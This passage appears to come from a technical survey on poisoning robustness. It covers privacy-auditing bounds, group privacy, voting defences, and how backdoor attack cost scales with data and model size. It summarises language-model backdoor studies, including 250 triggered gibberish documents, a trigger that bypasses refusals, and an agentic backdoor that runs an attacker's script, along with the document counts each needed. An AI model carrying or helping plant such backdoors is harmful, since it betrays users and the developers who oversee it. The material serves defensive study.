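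This is called privacy auditing. The proof gives an upper limit on the true ε, and an audit gives a lower limit. Most audits test DP-SGD, the standard method for protecting individual instances, which caps each instance's effect on every training step and adds noise.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* trains 500 models on clean data and 500 on data with k poisoned instances, then counts how many in each set react to the poison. Suppose 300 of the poisoned models and 200 of the clean ones react. At 99% confidence, the true rate is at least about 54% for the poisoned models and at most about 46% for the clean ones. If k is 1 and δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. For larger k, the auditor divides the result by k.

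The number of runs limits what an audit can detect. Even if all 500 poisoned models react and none of the clean ones do, the audit can only show that ε is at least 4.54. If the proven ε is 8, a gap will remain however good the attack is.

In 2020, the lower limits on ε found by attacks were still well below the proven values. For a small neural network trained on shopping records with a proven ε of 4, the paper's attack gave a lower limit of 0.46, and an older method gave 0.04. Most results were within a factor of about 12 of the proven value. Better accounting had already lowered the proven ε by factors of more than 1,000 compared with the simplest analysis, but the audits showed that no further gain of that size was possible.

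The measured ε also depended on details that the accounting ignores. On pictures of clothing, with a proven ε of 4 and a cap of 0.5, the measured ε was 0.89 when every training run started from the same parameters and 0.08 when the starting parameters were random, though the models were about equally accurate. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, exploited this by choosing the worst possible starting parameters. Their auditor didn't need to see inside the model. With a proven ε of 10, the audit gave 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. On samples of only 1,000 records, it gave 7.21 and 6.95.

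Auditors get closer still to the proven ε if they can set an instance's gradient directly instead of supplying a real image. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues did this in 2021 and 2023, and that audits now come within about 30% of the proven ε under a broad range of threat models. According to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), the 2023 method needs two training runs, and Steinke and colleagues reduced this to one. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves the one-run method and reaches 63% to 84% of the proven ε. The improved method can also detect programming errors, such as noise scaled for a cap half as large as the real one.

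These percentages limit how much a certificate could gain from better accounting. When δ is 0, the minimum number of poisoned instances is ln(τ)/ε, so lowering ε by 30% raises it by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. In the spine-patient example, halving the attacker's loss took at least 7 changed records. If an audit of that system came within 30% of the proven ε, perfect accounting could raise that minimum to 10 at most. If the best attack needed 100 records, most of the gap would have to come from something other than loose accounting.

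A tight audit is weak evidence that a better backdoor exists. The auditor can use any detectable difference between clean and poisoned models, while an attacker needs to cause a particular misbehaviour. The tightest audits also give the auditor powers that a real attacker may lack, such as choosing the starting parameters. If the attacker can't choose them, k* may be well above the certificate's minimum, but proving this would take an analysis that uses the random start.

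A low result is harder to interpret. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual training instances. It scores each instance using only that instance and the privately trained model, so they could prove that the filter doesn't increase ε. Existing audits of the filtered system gave values near 0, and even audits designed to get past the filter gave lower values than before. They conclude that either the system is more private than the proof shows, or the audits are missing something. This leaves the original question open, because an audit is itself an attack and may be weak.

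### Testing group privacy separately

An audit with one corrupted client or instance checks only the privacy accounting. To check group privacy as well, a researcher has to measure how the effect grows with k, the number of corrupted clients or instances.

Take the earlier example with a single round of training, noise of three times the cap and an ε of about 0.7, where 1% of clean training runs produce a model that misreads a stop sign. The table compares the highest misreading rate that group privacy allows with the exact limit from the formula for a shifted Gaussian:

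| Corrupted clients | Limit from group privacy | Exact limit for this noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 21% | 16% |
| 6 | 88% | 37% |

With one poisoned client, the limits agree, so the accounting isn't what makes the certificate loose. With six, group privacy allows more than twice the exact rate. No attack on this system could push the rate above 37%, so the extra 51 percentage points are entirely slack in the certificate.

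Loose group privacy bounds can also distort an audit. Suppose an auditor has an attack that reaches the exact limits. With one corrupted client, the auditor would correctly find an ε of about 0.7, but with six, the same calculation would give about 0.55, after allowing for δ. The
estimate falls, even though the attack is no weaker, because the auditor assumes that six clients can do as much damage as group privacy allows, which isn't true here. The 2020 audits used 1, 2, 4 or 8 poisoned instances and reported the best result, so some of their gaps may have come from this assumption.

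An operator can fix this part of a certificate by calculating the combined effect of k clients directly, without changing the system. For a single round with Gaussian noise, the exact formula is enough. Longer training needs a numerical method, such as the one based on privacy profiles.

### In what order to run the tests

It makes sense to begin with the checks that need no new theory. Suppose a certificate gives a minimum of 4 clients and the best known attack needs 60:

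1. Check that both numbers refer to the same system, attacker and target. The certificate may cover clients that send any update they like, while the attack only changed the clients' data. The 60 is still a valid upper bound, but model poisoning might need only 40.
2. Give the attacker everything the proof allows, even if it is unrealistic, such as the honest clients' updates and the starting parameters. If the number falls from 40 to 6, the certificate is nearly tight for the attacker it describes. To get a higher minimum for a realistic attacker, someone would have to prove a bound that takes that attacker's limits into account. If the number stays at 40, the cause is still unknown.
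3. Tighten the proof one part at a time. Audit ε with a single corrupted client. If the result is close to the proven value, better accounting won't help much, so recalculate the limit for several clients directly. If this raises the minimum from 4 to 9, at least 5 clients of the gap were certificate slack.
4. Shrink the system until a solver can find the exact attack cost, and run the attack and the certificate on the same small system. If the exact cost is 5, the attack needs 5 and the certificate gives 1, the certificate is the more likely cause of the gap in the large system too. If the attack needs 12 and the certificate gives 4, suspicion falls on the attack.

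The fourth test gives only a hint, because an attack that works perfectly on a linear model may fail on a deep network for reasons that don't arise in the small case. Sosnin and colleagues' method also counts poisoned instances. Using it for model poisoning would require adding variables for the updates that hostile clients send, and the solver already reached its time limit with six flipped labels.

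## Does attack cost grow with the number of clients or the amount of data?

Researchers often measure attack cost on small systems because large ones are too expensive to train repeatedly. Applying the result to a large system requires knowing how attack cost changes with size. Suppose an attack needs 100 poisoned instances out of 100,000. In a dataset of 100 million, the attacker would need 100,000 poisoned instances if the attack cost is a fixed share of the data, but still only 100 if it is a fixed count.

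Adding clean data makes an attack harder if the attacker must poison a fixed share of the training set. If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, a larger training set helps the attacker, who needs no more poison than before and has more places to put it.

### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack needs more poisoned samples as the training data grows. They used language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, about 22 times as many as the smallest.

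The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and trained three models for each setting. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, bringing the total to 72 models.

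An attack counted as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

U is therefore 250 for all four sizes. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had needed the same 0.0035% share at every size, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents. Earlier work on this kind of poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%.

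"Near-constant" is only as precise as the document counts tested. The attack might need just over 100 documents for the smallest model and 250 for the largest. If the number needed kept growing at that rate, a thousandfold increase in data would raise it about eightfold, which is far less than proportional but not constant. The training curves suggest even slower growth, because with 500 documents, models of all sizes learned the backdoor after reading a similar number of them. Three runs per setting are too few to satisfy the 5% rule at any one size, but the results agree across sizes, so they are unlikely to be due to luck.

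Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger of three Latin-sounding words followed. Adding clean data had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. According to a formula they fitted to the results, a 50% success rate takes 17 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean examples and 21 with 100,000. They warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

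The learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step, mattered more. In another fine-tuning experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer in German after the trigger. With 1,000 training examples in total, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80% success at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

### Why extra clean data may not dilute a backdoor

One explanation is that clean data hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to it. For example, if a linear classifier has one weight for the trigger, that weight doesn't affect the prediction on a clean example, because the trigger is absent. Training on clean examples therefore doesn't change the weight, no matter how many there are.

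Even in this simple case, the result depends on the training method. If training makes a single pass through the data, each poisoned example changes the weight by about the same amount however large the dataset is, so the attacker needs only a fixed number of them. If training instead minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty on large weights, the effect of the poisoned examples is proportional to their share of the data, so the attacker must poison a fixed share of it.

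Souly and colleagues suggest another reason. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn a behavior, so the two effects might roughly cancel out.

Some of their experiments changed the amount of clean data but kept the model the same size. The fine-tuning tests varied the amount a hundredfold. In another test, they took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at three points in its original training and added entirely poisoned batches. Each time, it learned to switch from English to German after about four of these batches, although by the last point it had been trained on four times as much clean text as at the first. Larger models' faster learning can't explain these results, so the amount of clean data seems to have little effect on how easily a model learns a backdoor.

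Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, far more than 250. Concentrating poisoned examples in a few batches appears to make each one less effective, and the researchers suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of training steps that include poison. Documents scattered at random through a huge corpus mostly land in separate steps, which helps the attacker.

Clean data weaken a backdoor more when they come after the poison. Further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia, and about 100,000 clean examples almost erased it in Llama when all the poison came at the start. This could matter for very large datasets, where a fixed number of poisoned documents would be spread further apart. With 250 poisoned documents, the gap between one and the next was about 48 million tokens for the smallest model trained from scratch and about a billion for the largest. In a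 corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the gap would be 60 billion, and the model might forget more between poisoned documents than it learned from each. The experiments used too little data to show whether this would happen.

The first explanation also assumes that the trigger is rare. If the attacker picks a phrase that occurs in one in a million clean documents, a corpus ten times as large contains ten times as many examples of the model's normal response to it, so the attack cost may grow with the data.

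An attacker who wants to damage the model's general performance competes directly with the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share p of the training tokens and found that perplexity on clean text rose by a relative amount of roughly C × pᵃ, where C and a are fitted constants. If C and a stay the same, a given amount of damage requires a fixed share of the data, so the number of poisoned tokens needed grows in proportion to the dataset. Both constants changed with model size and during training, so the required share is not the same for every model.

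### Where 250 documents were not enough

Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, an easy behaviour to teach, and measured it before post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but in a simplified test, 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%.

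Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor with a harder goal, making an agent download and run the attacker's script. They trained models from scratch on poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name.

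The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Model size | Training tokens | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | rare string | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | rare string | 0% | – | 20.8% |
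| 4 billion | 100 billion | rare string | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | file path | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | file path | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | file path | 0% | – | – |

Only one of these runs gives an upper bound on the attack cost for a target of 10%, and that bound is 50,000 documents. So 250 documents is not a general attack cost for language models. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

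The results don't contradict those for gibberish, because the behaviour and the training procedure were both different. The documents were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens compared with 1,680, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text. The results also don't show that attack cost grows with the dataset, since a hard behaviour might need 50,000 documents at every dataset size.

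In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues kept the corpus and the amount of poison fixed and changed only the model. With 0.1% poison and the file-path trigger, the attack's average success rate after post-training was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. This supports the idea that larger models learn a backdoor from less poison, at least up to 4 billion parameters.

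### What the best defence could tolerate

These experiments used ordinary training, which does nothing to resist poison. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison the best possible defence could tolerate. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, then with N training examples no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

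Under the conjecture, the most poisoning that any defence can tolerate for a given task is a fixed share of the data. If a task takes 100 examples to learn, the limit is around 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 and around 10,000 in a dataset of a million. The attacker in the conjecture knows what clean data look like and can both add and remove examples.

The conjecture is easiest to see in a pure memorisation task, one of three types of task for which the paper proves it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs and their labels are unrelated. A learner must see an input to know its label, and seeing any given input takes on the order of 1,000 random examples. In a dataset of 50,000, each input appears about 50 times. An attacker who relabels all 50 copies of an input removes all evidence of its true label, so no defence can recover it.

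More generally, two possible sources of data can differ in only 1% of examples but require different answers for some input. A learner needs on the order of 100 examples to tell them apart reliably. An attacker can make data from one source look like data from the other by changing about 1% of the training set. This argument doesn't prove the conjecture for every task.

Voting can come close to the limit. Suppose the task takes 500 examples to learn. A defender with 50,000 examples can train 100 models on 500 each, and if the models vote 80 to 20 for the right label, about 30 added or removed examples can create a tie. With 500,000 examples, the defender could train 1,000 models, and a tie would take about 300 changes at the same vote split.

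A more data-efficient learner also helps, because each model needs less data and the defender can train more models. Wang and colleagues used better data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training images. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples that voting could provably tolerate on CIFAR-10, and more than tripled it on a traffic-sign dataset.

The conjecture limits how many poisoned examples the best defence can tolerate but doesn't guarantee that ordinary training can tolerate as many, so it isn't refuted by the finding that 250 documents can poison language models of very different sizes. Only a defence that tolerates far more than N/n poisoned examples would refute it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier theory suggesting that poisoning is defendable when the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset, a condition that a fixed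 250 documents would meet. More data could make a system safer, but only if the training procedure uses the data for protection.

Doing this for a large language model would be difficult. To outvote 250 poisoned models, a defender needs at least 251 clean ones that agree, or 501 models in total. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 501 parts gives each model about 519 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Some abilities may also take nearly the whole corpus to learn, in which case N/n is close to 1 and no defence could protect them.

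Voting is more realistic when fine-tuning, since each model starts already trained. Ghitu and Wicker report that voting in this setting lowered the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

The conjecture concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture can overestimate the strength of attacks on overall accuracy, which have to use the same poison against every input.

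### How certified bounds change with size

The privacy bound depends on ε and δ but not on the number of clients, so a system with 200 clients and one with 200 million have the same certified minimum number of poisoned clients if ε, δ and the target are the same. But a larger system can use a smaller ε, because the server adds noise to the sum of the updates and then divides by the number of clients. With ten times as many clients, it can add ten times as much noise without making the average noisier.

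The table compares this with voting between groups of clients. For privacy, it uses the exact limits from the earlier single-round stop-sign example, with noise three times the cap for 100 clients and a target of 50% misread signs. For voting, the groups split as in the earlier cat-and-dog example (72% to 18%), and a tie counts as a success for the attacker.

| Clients | Privacy, same noise | Privacy, noise grows with clients | Voting, always 50 groups | Voting, always 2 clients per group |
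|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 70 | 14 | 135 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 698 | 14 | 1,350 |

The same certificate can therefore give a fixed count or a fixed share, depending on how the operator groups the extra clients. If the number of groups stays at 50, each model learns from more clients as the system grows and should become more accurate. This may widen the lead, but even a unanimous vote can't guarantee that an attack needs more than 25 poisoned clients. If each group stays at two clients, the bound keeps rising as clients join. This works only if two clients have enough data to teach the task and new clients' data are as useful as the existing clients' data.

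In training with many rounds, ε also falls if the server draws the same number of clients per round from a larger population, but it rises again if the server adds rounds to make use of the new clients.

### From documents to clients

Federated experiments give upper bounds on attack cost for particular numbers of clients, so they don't show how it grows. Under plain averaging, Naseri and colleagues planted a backdoor with one attacker among 2,400 clients. *XFED* used 100 clients in one experiment and 10,000 in another, but on different tasks, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size. For attacks on accuracy, the error formula of Chen, Zhang and Huang suggests that an attacker needs a fixed share of the clients.

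The language-model results don't show that 250 hostile clients are enough to attack every federated system, or that an attack needs that many. In the experiments that trained language models from scratch, the model processed each poisoned document once, however large the corpus was, whereas a malicious client can take part in federated training many times or never.

Suppose a backdoor needs 250 malicious updates, and training consists of 1,000 rounds with 100 clients each. If there are 1,000 clients, each takes part about 100 times, so three malicious clients are enough. If there are 100,000, each takes part about once, so the attacker needs about 250 malicious clients. The number of malicious clients needed grows in proportion to the population, even though the number of malicious updates stays the same. If training on the larger population lasted 100 times as long, three malicious clients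 would be enough again, provided the backdoor didn't fade between their turns.

Attack cost also depends on the server's defence. Ordinary language model training uses every document in the corpus, but a federated server may cap the size of an unusual update or discard it. With a cap, k malicious clients can shift the average in proportion to their share of the round, so a number of clients that works among 100 participants may do very little among 10,000. The attack cost can stay at 1 if there is no cap, because a single client can scale up its update.

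Researchers could measure the effect of size directly by increasing the number of clients while keeping the task, the data per client, the defence and the number of turns each client takes the same. They would then have to find U again at each size, using attacks designed for the defence.
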